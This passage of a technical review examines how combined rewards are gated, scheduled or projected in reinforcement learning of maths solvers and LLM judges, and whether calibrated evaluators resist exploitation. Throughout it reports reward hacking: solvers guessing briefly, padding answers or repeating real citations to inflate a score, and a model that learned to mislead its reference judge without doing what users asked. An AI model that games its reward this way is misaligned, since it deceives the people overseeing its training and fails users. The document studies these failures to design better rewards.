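| Chance that the primary behavior succeeds (ρ) | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary behavior | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary behavior |
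| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means even a ratio of one to a thousand was too high. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, and one weight has to be safe for all of them. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, keeps the safe ratio at ρ. However, the experiments tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it also collapsed, so they don't show whether a small weight would have worked.

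For rewards of 0 or 1, taking the smaller one is the same as multiplying them. A wrong answer then earns nothing, which puts this rule outside the theorem, yet training with it collapsed in three of the four maths runs and stalled in the other. The problem is that a right answer without the auxiliary property also earns nothing. A correct solution of 300 tokens gets 0, while a nine-token guess gets 1 if it is right. With the grading flaw, only the 5% of problems with negative answers can earn a reward, and a solver can earn it on those by learning to answer with negative numbers.

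Multiplying the terms has worked better in evaluators. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the rationale reward by the outcome reward, and J1's both-orders rule in effect multiplies two verdict rewards. In both cases the second factor rewards more of the work that makes a verdict right, either finding real faults or judging the pair correctly again, whereas rewarding brevity drew the solvers away from that work.

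### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li, Woo and colleagues' own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on each reward alone, for 300 steps in these experiments.
2. Measure how far each copy has moved from the original. The measure, reverse KL divergence per token, is high when a copy writes text that the original would hardly ever produce.
3. Choose the reward whose copy moved least as the "anchor", discard the copies and return to the original model.
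4. Train on all the rewards together, paying the others only for outputs that also earn the anchor reward.

With accuracy as the anchor and one auxiliary reward, the formula is:

R = R_accuracy × (1 + λR_auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

Here λ sets the size of the bonus. The table compares the reward for each combination of success and failure.

| Right answer? | Auxiliary success? | Equal sum (halved) | 0.9/0.1 sum | Product or minimum | TAG, λ = 1 | TAG, any λ |
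| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + λ) |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

TAG is the only rule here that gives no reward for auxiliary success alone but still rewards a right answer alone. In the three-behavior model, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that it leads to the primary behavior for any positive λ if accuracy is the anchor and the primary behavior sometimes succeeds. In the brevity experiment, it shortened the 4B solver's responses by 44% compared with accuracy-only training, from 310 tokens to 175, but lowered pass@4 by about five points.

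Step 3 is based on the idea that exploits tend to look nothing like a model's ordinary output. Copies of the Qwen solvers trained on an auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on accuracy, so the method chose accuracy as the anchor every time. It could choose wrongly for an evaluator that already follows the required format, because training on format alone would barely change the model and format might then become the anchor. Developers of evaluators can skip this choice because they already know that the accuracy of the verdict takes priority.

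Skipping it also saves the compute needed for the copies. Each copy used about 7.5% as much data as the main run (300 batches of 32, compared with 500 batches of 256). TAG also assumes a single main objective, and Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that little movement doesn't prove a reward matches the developer's goals.

### What a gate leaves open

Even with TAG, 37% of the 4B solver's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% after accuracy-only training. The gate pays nothing for these, but at λ = 1 it pays twice as much for a short right answer as for a long one. A solver therefore gains from short answers unless they cost it at least half its chance of being right. In general, if only the quick method earns the bonus, a gate favors it over the careful method when:

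p_quick > p_careful / (1 + λ)

Here each p is the method's chance of being right. The condition is easier to meet for a pairwise evaluator, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a gated bonus rewards short reasoning, and a careful judgment is right 80% of the time but is too long to qualify. At λ = 1, the careful judgment gets an average reward of 0.40 and a quick guess gets 0.50. The careful judgment would get the higher average reward only if λ were below 0.6.

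The 1.7B solver never resorted to guessing on every problem. Its accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ rose from 0.25 to 4, probably because it had found short worked solutions that earned more reward than guesses. Two Llama solvers did less well. With TAG and a brevity reward, they reached 65.7% and 62.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% when rewarded for accuracy alone. Some rival rules came close to TAG, at 55% to 62%.

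A gate doesn't guarantee that training reinforces every right verdict, either. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct output can get a negative advantage when other terms are added to the reward, and the same can happen under a gate. Suppose four of eight verdicts are right and earn the bonus, two are right but don't earn it, and two are wrong. At λ = 1, the two right verdicts without the bonus get a reward of 0.5 each, below the average of 0.625, so their advantage is −0.30. At λ = 0.25, it would be +0.24.

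The condition that opens the gate matters too. Gwak and Ritter paid their maths solver's auxiliary reward for agreeing with the majority answer, and they note that all the sampled answers may agree on a wrong one. When scores are graded, the gate can open by degrees. For a search agent whose answers get an F1 score from 0 to 1, *What Broke & Why* recommends:

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of auxiliary terms)

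The auxiliary terms are multiplied by a factor that is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. One of those terms penalizes the agent's actions, so a completely wrong answer incurs no such penalty.

### Retiring a reward when it stops helping

A model can also exploit an auxiliary term while answering correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave their judge a bonus for its reasons only when its verdict was right, and the judge still learned to repeat its critiques. One response is to limit how long a term stays in the reward.

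Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve legal problems. The main rewards, such as accuracy, apply throughout training. Six auxiliary rewards apply one at a time, covering layout, citation format, style, whether the cited statutes are real, and whether they support the conclusion. Every 100 steps, a program tests the model on separate development cases. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, the program drops the current auxiliary reward, restores the best checkpoint from that reward's stage and starts the next reward. After the sixth, training continues on the main rewards alone.

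In a separate experiment without the schedule, the reward for real statutes is the share of citations that match an actual law. A response with two real citations and one invented one scores 0.67, but repeating a real citation nine more times raises the score to 0.92.

| Training | Choosing the right statutes | Share of real citations (the reward) | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
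| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Reward scheduled | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the solver learned to repeat itself and hardly improved at choosing the right statutes. Scheduling the reward prevented most of this. Making the reward conditional on a correct answer would not have prevented it, because repeated citations would still earn reward in every correct response.

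Scheduling brought modest overall gains. The average score on the main benchmark was 0.7684 with the main rewards alone, 0.7671 with all six auxiliary rewards always on and 0.7786 with the full schedule. The schedule scored 0.7718 without the return to the best checkpoint, so about two thirds of its gain over the main rewards alone depended on that step. Retraining after each return can add up to 80% more training steps.

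An evaluator's schedule would need development pairs that expose shortcuts, such as pairs presented in both orders or pairs in which the shorter answer is better, because ordinary accuracy could keep rising while the evaluator relied on length. Dropping a calibration term is also risky, since further training on accuracy alone tends to make models overconfident again.

### Keeping a separate gradient for each objective

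A developer can also combine the objectives later, in the update itself. The gradient of a reward is the direction of parameter change that raises that reward fastest. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, compute one gradient per reward and then look at the angle between them. If the two are compatible, the method adds them after partly evening out their sizes. If they conflict and one objective has priority, it removes the part of the other gradient that opposes the priority one:

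g′_length = g_length − [(g_accuracy · g_length) / ‖g_accuracy‖²] × g_accuracy

If the accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and the length gradient is (−0.5, 1), their plain sum is (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on accuracy. The correction changes the length gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1).

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter maths solver with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The figures are averages over five test sets.

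| Training | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |
| ORPG's separate gradients, simply added | 66.0% | 2,400 |

Most of ORPG's lead over GRPO remains when the gradients are simply added. What remains likely comes from a gate in the length term, which compares right answers only with each other and is zero for wrong ones. The special rules for combining gradients add 0.6 points. But ORPG did worse than GRPO when Fang and colleagues cut all responses off at 2,048 tokens, with its solver right on 47.0% of problems and GRPO's on 51.1%.

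The method requires a separate full gradient for each reward, and Fang and colleagues implemented it for only two rewards. It could suit a calibration term, because it would keep the penalty for confident errors while stopping that term from directly opposing accuracy. Fang and colleagues tested it on length, and on helpfulness and safety, but not on calibration.

### Gating an evaluator's consistency, reasons and format

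The auxiliary rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking* were brevity, speed and planted flaws, and all were applied to solvers. They did not include calibration or consistency, so applying the results to evaluators is partly inference.

Suppose a judge receives a bonus of weight w for giving the same verdict in both orders. If the bonus requires only agreement, the hypothetical judge that reads the answers scores 0.80 + 0.68w and the length rule scores 0.70 + w, so the length rule wins once w exceeds about 0.31. If both verdicts must also be correct, the length rule wins only when w is above 1.67. Requiring correctness therefore makes a much larger weight safe and stops rewarding consistent errors, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a stable shortcut.

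A reward for reasons can be made conditional on a correct verdict (a gate) or multiplied by the accuracy reward (a product). Both give no reward for a wrong verdict. A product also gives no reward for a correct verdict whose reasons match no human point. This pushes harder for good reasons but penalizes a sound judgment if the matching model makes a mistake. Apart from its penalty for unreadable output, Wang, Wang and colleagues' rule is TAG's reward multiplied by 1 + λ.

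TIR-Judge's reward for format and tool use is a gate, the same as TAG's with λ = 9. It did better than a plain sum on PPE Correctness and slightly worse on IFBench. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of gating against adding on an evaluator.

### Why calibration needs its penalty for wrong verdicts

Gating has the opposite effect on a calibration term, whose most important job is to penalize confident errors. With stated confidence q and weight k, the two versions pay:

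| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier term, ungated | 1 − k(1 − q)² | −kq² |
| Brier term, gated on accuracy | 1 − k(1 − q)² | 0 |

If the verdict is right with probability p, the gated version pays on average:

Expected R = p − kp(1 − q)²

This rises with q all the way to 1, whatever p is. The evaluator therefore does best by claiming certainty every time, even on pairs where it is guessing. At k = 1 the average rewards are:

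| Chance of being right | Ungated, honest | Ungated, claiming 100% | Gated, honest | Gated, claiming 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.637 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.891 | 0.90 |

Damani and colleagues prove that honest confidence maximizes the expected reward if and only if the calibration score is a proper scoring rule, and the gated Brier term isn't one. It is worse than no calibration term because, as Tan and colleagues point out, an accuracy-only reward has no built-in bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence, whereas the gated term directly rewards overconfidence. The gated term also gives no signal when every verdict in a group is wrong, which is when lowering the evaluator's confidence matters most.

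A penalty for wrong verdicts can still encourage overconfidence if it has the wrong form. *SEVA*'s calibration term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence for a right verdict and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence for a wrong one. If q is the stated confidence and p is the probability that the verdict is right, the average reward is q(0.25p − 0.10), so full confidence is best whenever p is above 40%. This is always the case for an evaluator that chooses the likelier of two verdicts, because p is then at least 50%. The paper attributes a remaining bias towards negative verdicts to this term.

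A developer might want a gate because the ordinary Brier reward at k = 1 gives 0 to both right and wrong answers when confidence is zero. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, solves this without a gate. Its reward is at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, and it still penalizes confident errors. Doubling the accuracy reward has the same effect. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, 2a − (q − a)² is between 1 and 2 for right answers and between −1 and 0 for wrong ones, and reporting honest confidence still gives the highest expected reward.

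A developer could therefore gate the consistency and rationale terms and add the Brier term outside the gate, but would need to scale the rewards carefully. TAG's formula lowers the reward for a right verdict that earns no bonuses to 1/(1 + λ), which lowers the largest safe Brier weight in the same proportion. With two possible verdicts and a reward of 0 for unreadable output, that limit falls from 2 to 1 at λ = 1. Giving 1 for the right verdict and adding the bonuses on top, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did, keeps the limit at 2.

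## Is an evaluator trained this way harder for another model to exploit?

An evaluator that is accurate and calibrated on its training answers may not stay so when used as a reward, because the model trained on that reward starts to write different answers.

### How a calibrated shortcut stops working

An evaluator that rates single answers by length alone can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the downstream model gets half its questions right, and 70% of its right answers are long but only 30% of its wrong ones are. A long answer is then right 70% of the time and a short one 30%. If the evaluator rates them 0.7 and 0.3, its ratings match those rates, and the model's average reward of 0.5 equals its accuracy.

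Training then favors long answers until the model pads all of them. The average reward rises to 0.7, but the model still gets only half its questions right, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.2. Every answer now earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training does not undo the padding.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, states that an evaluator that predicts well on the original answers may predict poorly on answers from a model optimized against it. Yet almost every error rate in the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed comes from a fixed set of outputs. In one exception, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

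### Judges calibrated before training

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measures how fast and how far models exploit a judge. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school maths problems. The judges were eight general-purpose models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no special training in judging. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and the probability it gave to "Yes, this is correct" became the reward. Wang calibrated each judge on the solvers' answers before training.

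For each of 12 combinations of judge and solver, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers. At the start, the judges also accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers. After 100 steps, the best judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%.

The solvers hardly improved. The largest average gain on 200 test problems was 3.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. Accuracy fell with the weaker judges, and with one of them the smaller solver dropped from 33% to 2%. The larger solver gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so it could have learned something from a better reward. The smaller solver showed no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve is weaker evidence against the judges.

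The initial calibration could not have prevented this. It adjusts a judge's raw score with two fitted numbers, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the answers. If the judge scored a wrong answer above a right one before calibration, it still does afterwards, and GRPO still reinforces the wrong one. A calibration term in the evaluator's training reward might change the order, because it changes the evaluator itself.

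The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong plan and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. The judges' main problem was missing errors, so a judge with no preference for length would presumably have accepted these answers too.

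Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less by the solver in the end (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation is loose enough to allow exceptions. In the pair of related judges described earlier, the more accurate one was exploited more often.

A judge's lead over the solver seems to matter less than one might expect. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and solver are too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's own ability, and only one judge was smaller than its solver. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers the case of a judge weaker than the model it trains, weakening the judge also led to faster exploitation. Adding a critic to argue against the model's answers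 kept the judge reliable for longer without changing the judge.

### A calibrated evaluator that held up for 100 steps

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), by Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor, gives a more encouraging result. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the evaluator. The evaluator has about 26 billion parameters. It reads a solution and, without writing any reasoning, returns a probability that the final answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect".

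They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter solver on competition maths, then repeated the training with three other rewards. The first came from the answer key. The second was random, because Qwen models sometimes improve at maths even when the reward carries no information. The third came from a judge with the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure, but which took its probability from its ordinary next-word predictions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, after 100 steps. They measured calibration error on the solver's own answers during training.

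| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Gain in points | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 | |
| Judge on the same model | 75.5% | 3.35 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated evaluator | 76.8% | 4.65 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 | |

The random-reward run suggests that training alone doesn't explain the gain. The evaluator did about as well as the answer key without seeing it. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 points below the solver's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the solver was exploiting the evaluator.

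Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the evaluator only after it was trained, so their experiment does not test calibration as a reward term. They fitted two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze them.

The comparison also doesn't show that better calibration produced a better solver. The two judged runs differ by 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1, which includes zero. The better-calibrated evaluator was also better at ranking answers. When only one of eight answers was right, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other evaluator. Even a clear difference between the solvers could have come from better ranking rather than better calibration.

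Much of the difference in calibration may not have affected training. The other judge's average reward was 9 to 13 points below the true accuracy, which accounts for most of its calibration error. If a judge underrates every answer to a problem by the same amount, the error disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. If it underrates only the right answers, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction.

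A run of 100 steps is short but long enough to rule out the rapid exploitation that Wang saw. Wang's solvers reached the lower of two exploitation thresholds after about 13 to 49 steps, writing 64 answers per step, while the solver in this run wrote 256. Exploitation can also start late. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but when training continued well past that point, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising.

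### Overconfidence on hard problems

The evaluator's calibration was worse in a separate 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the solver mostly failed. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The reward in this run also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would give 1 and 0. The solver's score on MATH500 rose to 74.1%. A solver trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%, but the difference is within the noise.

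An evaluator can become overconfident in this way without any exploitation. Of the answers used to fit the calibration, 36% were right, so a rating of 50% means the evidence raised the odds of a right answer from 36:64 to 50:50, a factor of about 1.8. On problems where only 17% of answers are right, the same evidence raises the odds from 17:83 to about 27:73. The rating should then be about 27%, but the frozen calibration still gives 50%. On the full training set, the solver was right more than 36% of the time, and the evaluator was underconfident, as this explanation predicts.

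Fresh labels can correct such a shift. On code, where the evaluator was also overconfident, refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled answers reduced its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest doing the same for hard maths problems.

Preventing exploitation also requires labels, but they must be for answers that the downstream model currently writes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts how well proposals will work. The method periodically carries out some of the proposals that are currently rated highest and adds their real outcomes to the records the reward model uses to make predictions. Checking the highest-rated proposals makes sense because mistaken approvals end up among them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of prompts prevented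 the late collapse.

### Equal agreement, different downstream models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) shows that an evaluator's accuracy on fixed answers does not determine how well it works as a reward, so auxiliary terms might help even without raising accuracy. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to predict those scores, trained downstream models against the smaller judges, and had the reference judge score the results.

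Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The table shows four judges, all built on Qwen3 models. Agreement with the reference judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Reference judge's scores for the downstream models |
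| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |

All the downstream models earned high scores from the judge that trained them. The two judges with agreement near 89.5 differ by less than half a point, and the two near 86 differ by even less. Yet in each pair, only one judge trained a model that the reference judge rated highly.

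However, the best-scoring model had learned to get high scores by writing answers that misled the reference judge without doing what the user asked. The team read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy still worked after they rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times. The small judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning and probably its weaknesses, so a model that misled a small judge could also mislead the reference judge. Scores began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, far longer than the run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

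The difference between the judges also came from imitation, not from the terms of their reward, which favored scores close to the reference and penalized unreadable output. After imitation, the reward mainly cut unreadable output from 5–10% of judgments to below 1%.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found an apparently opposite result for judges of creative writing. Judges trained with GRPO to reason first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered at once, at all five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the downstream model reached a higher peak rating with a judge that answered at once. Within a single training run, the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters also rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better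 downstream model.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did poorly as rewards, and most evaluators with auxiliary terms are trained that way. The winning judges in both studies also resembled the reference judge, which may partly explain why they won. In the March study, the reference judge reasons, and the winners had copied its reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference judge answers at once, as the winners did. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility. When they asked a different model to compare the stories, the supposedly better ones won only 42 of 80 times, which is no clear advantage.

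This study also included a consistency bonus, which doubled the reward for a right verdict if the majority of verdicts was right in both orders. But the bonus doubled the reward for every right verdict in a group and left the reward for wrong ones at 0, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled it. As Raychev and colleagues point out, their results therefore don't show whether the bonus helps.

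### What each term could add

A downstream model cannot choose the position in which a judge sees its answer, so it cannot exploit order bias if the order is random. Even a judge that is right on 90% of pairs in one order and 30% in the other still picks the better answer 60% of the time, which is a weak signal but in the right direction. A judge that picks the longer answer gives a stronger signal at first, choosing the better answer 70% of the time, but the downstream model can win almost every comparison by writing more.

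A consistency term mainly removes noise. But on pairs where the judge is unsure, it can shift the judge from relying on the answers' position to relying on their length, which makes the judge easier to exploit. Developers can also correct for order when they use the judge. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of training answers in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

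Calibrated confidence could slow exploitation if the downstream model's reward is the probability itself. The evaluator that relies on length gives long answers 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so padding an answer raises its reward by 0.4, compared with 1 if the evaluator gave only yes-or-no verdicts. A weak cue therefore still affects the model's training, but less than strong evidence does. This also depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* does. When a group contains only those two ratings, the division would make the training signal as strong as it is with yes-or-no verdicts.

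The evidence on reasons and format is mixed. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching human reasons, and a model trained with that judge did better at creative writing on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge's verdicts were also more accurate, so the improvement could have come from better verdicts or better reasons.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, changed only the instructions given to judges of medical and scientific answers, and had a stronger model score the downstream models. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best downstream result in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor critique can lead such a judge to the wrong verdict. A format rule that requires reasoning before the verdict could therefore worsen downstream results, although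 many of the differences were small.

In the same study, a 20-billion-parameter judge trained better models in seven of eight comparisons when it gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts. But the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. An auxiliary term that breaks ties could help a downstream model for the same reason, even if it does nothing to prevent shortcuts.

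*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) targeted exploitation directly by training reward models on inputs designed to manipulate them. A model judge preferred the models trained with these reward models to those trained with an ordinary one, and the benefit was larger than the reward models' scores on fixed tests would suggest. This supports the idea that a training method can improve an evaluator in ways other than accuracy, but it doesn't show that the auxiliary terms discussed here do so.

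### The missing comparison

To find out whether the terms add anything beyond accuracy, a team would need to train several evaluators from the same model on the same pairs, one with the accuracy reward alone and each of the others with accuracy plus one term. Raj and colleagues' reward would be a good starting point because it already combines several such terms. They also subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a term would not cancel as Raychev and colleagues' bonus did.

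The evaluators should be equally accurate on a fixed test before any of them serves as a reward. The team could achieve this by ending training earlier for the more accurate ones. But training length can itself affect an evaluator's usefulness, so the team should also compare the evaluators at the end of training.

Each evaluator would then provide the reward for training copies of the same downstream model, alongside control runs that use either a random reward or one based on the correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that results depend on whether the reward model and the downstream model come from the same family, so the comparison needs at least one model from another family. Runs should last well over 1,000 steps because the exploit appeared so late in the March study.

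The final score must come from a source that the downstream model cannot have learned to fool. On maths problems, that can be an answer key hidden from the evaluator. For open-ended writing, people would have to judge the answers without knowing which evaluator had trained which model. A second language model is a weaker check, especially if it supplied the evaluators' labels. As training goes on, the team should track the share of wrong answers that each evaluator accepts, not just the final score, because a model can look fine at step 100 and collapse later.

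Such a study also needs enough test problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used 500, which gave an interval of ±1.8 points around the difference between the two judged runs. Detecting a true difference of 1.3 points four times out of five would take about 2,000 problems, as well as repeated training runs.

Teams use substitute tests partly to save compute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* acknowledges that training a separate model with each judge would be the strongest test. Instead, it has each judge pick the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament, which avoids several full training runs. In creative writing, the new judge's picks won 7.6 percentage points more often than those of a judge trained with Dr. GRPO.

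But picking from eight answers puts little optimization pressure on a judge. By a standard formula, choosing the best of n answers can shift a model's output by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight answers. In the two combinations for which Wang compared this distance, the solvers had moved between 5 and 16 by the time they passed the lower exploitation threshold. So a judge that does well in the tournament could still fail when used as a reward.

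The full comparison takes little compute for small maths models. Wang's whole study, with more than 40 training runs, used about 67 GPU-hours. Open-ended writing takes far more, since a single 1,200-step run in the March study took about five days on 64 GPUs.
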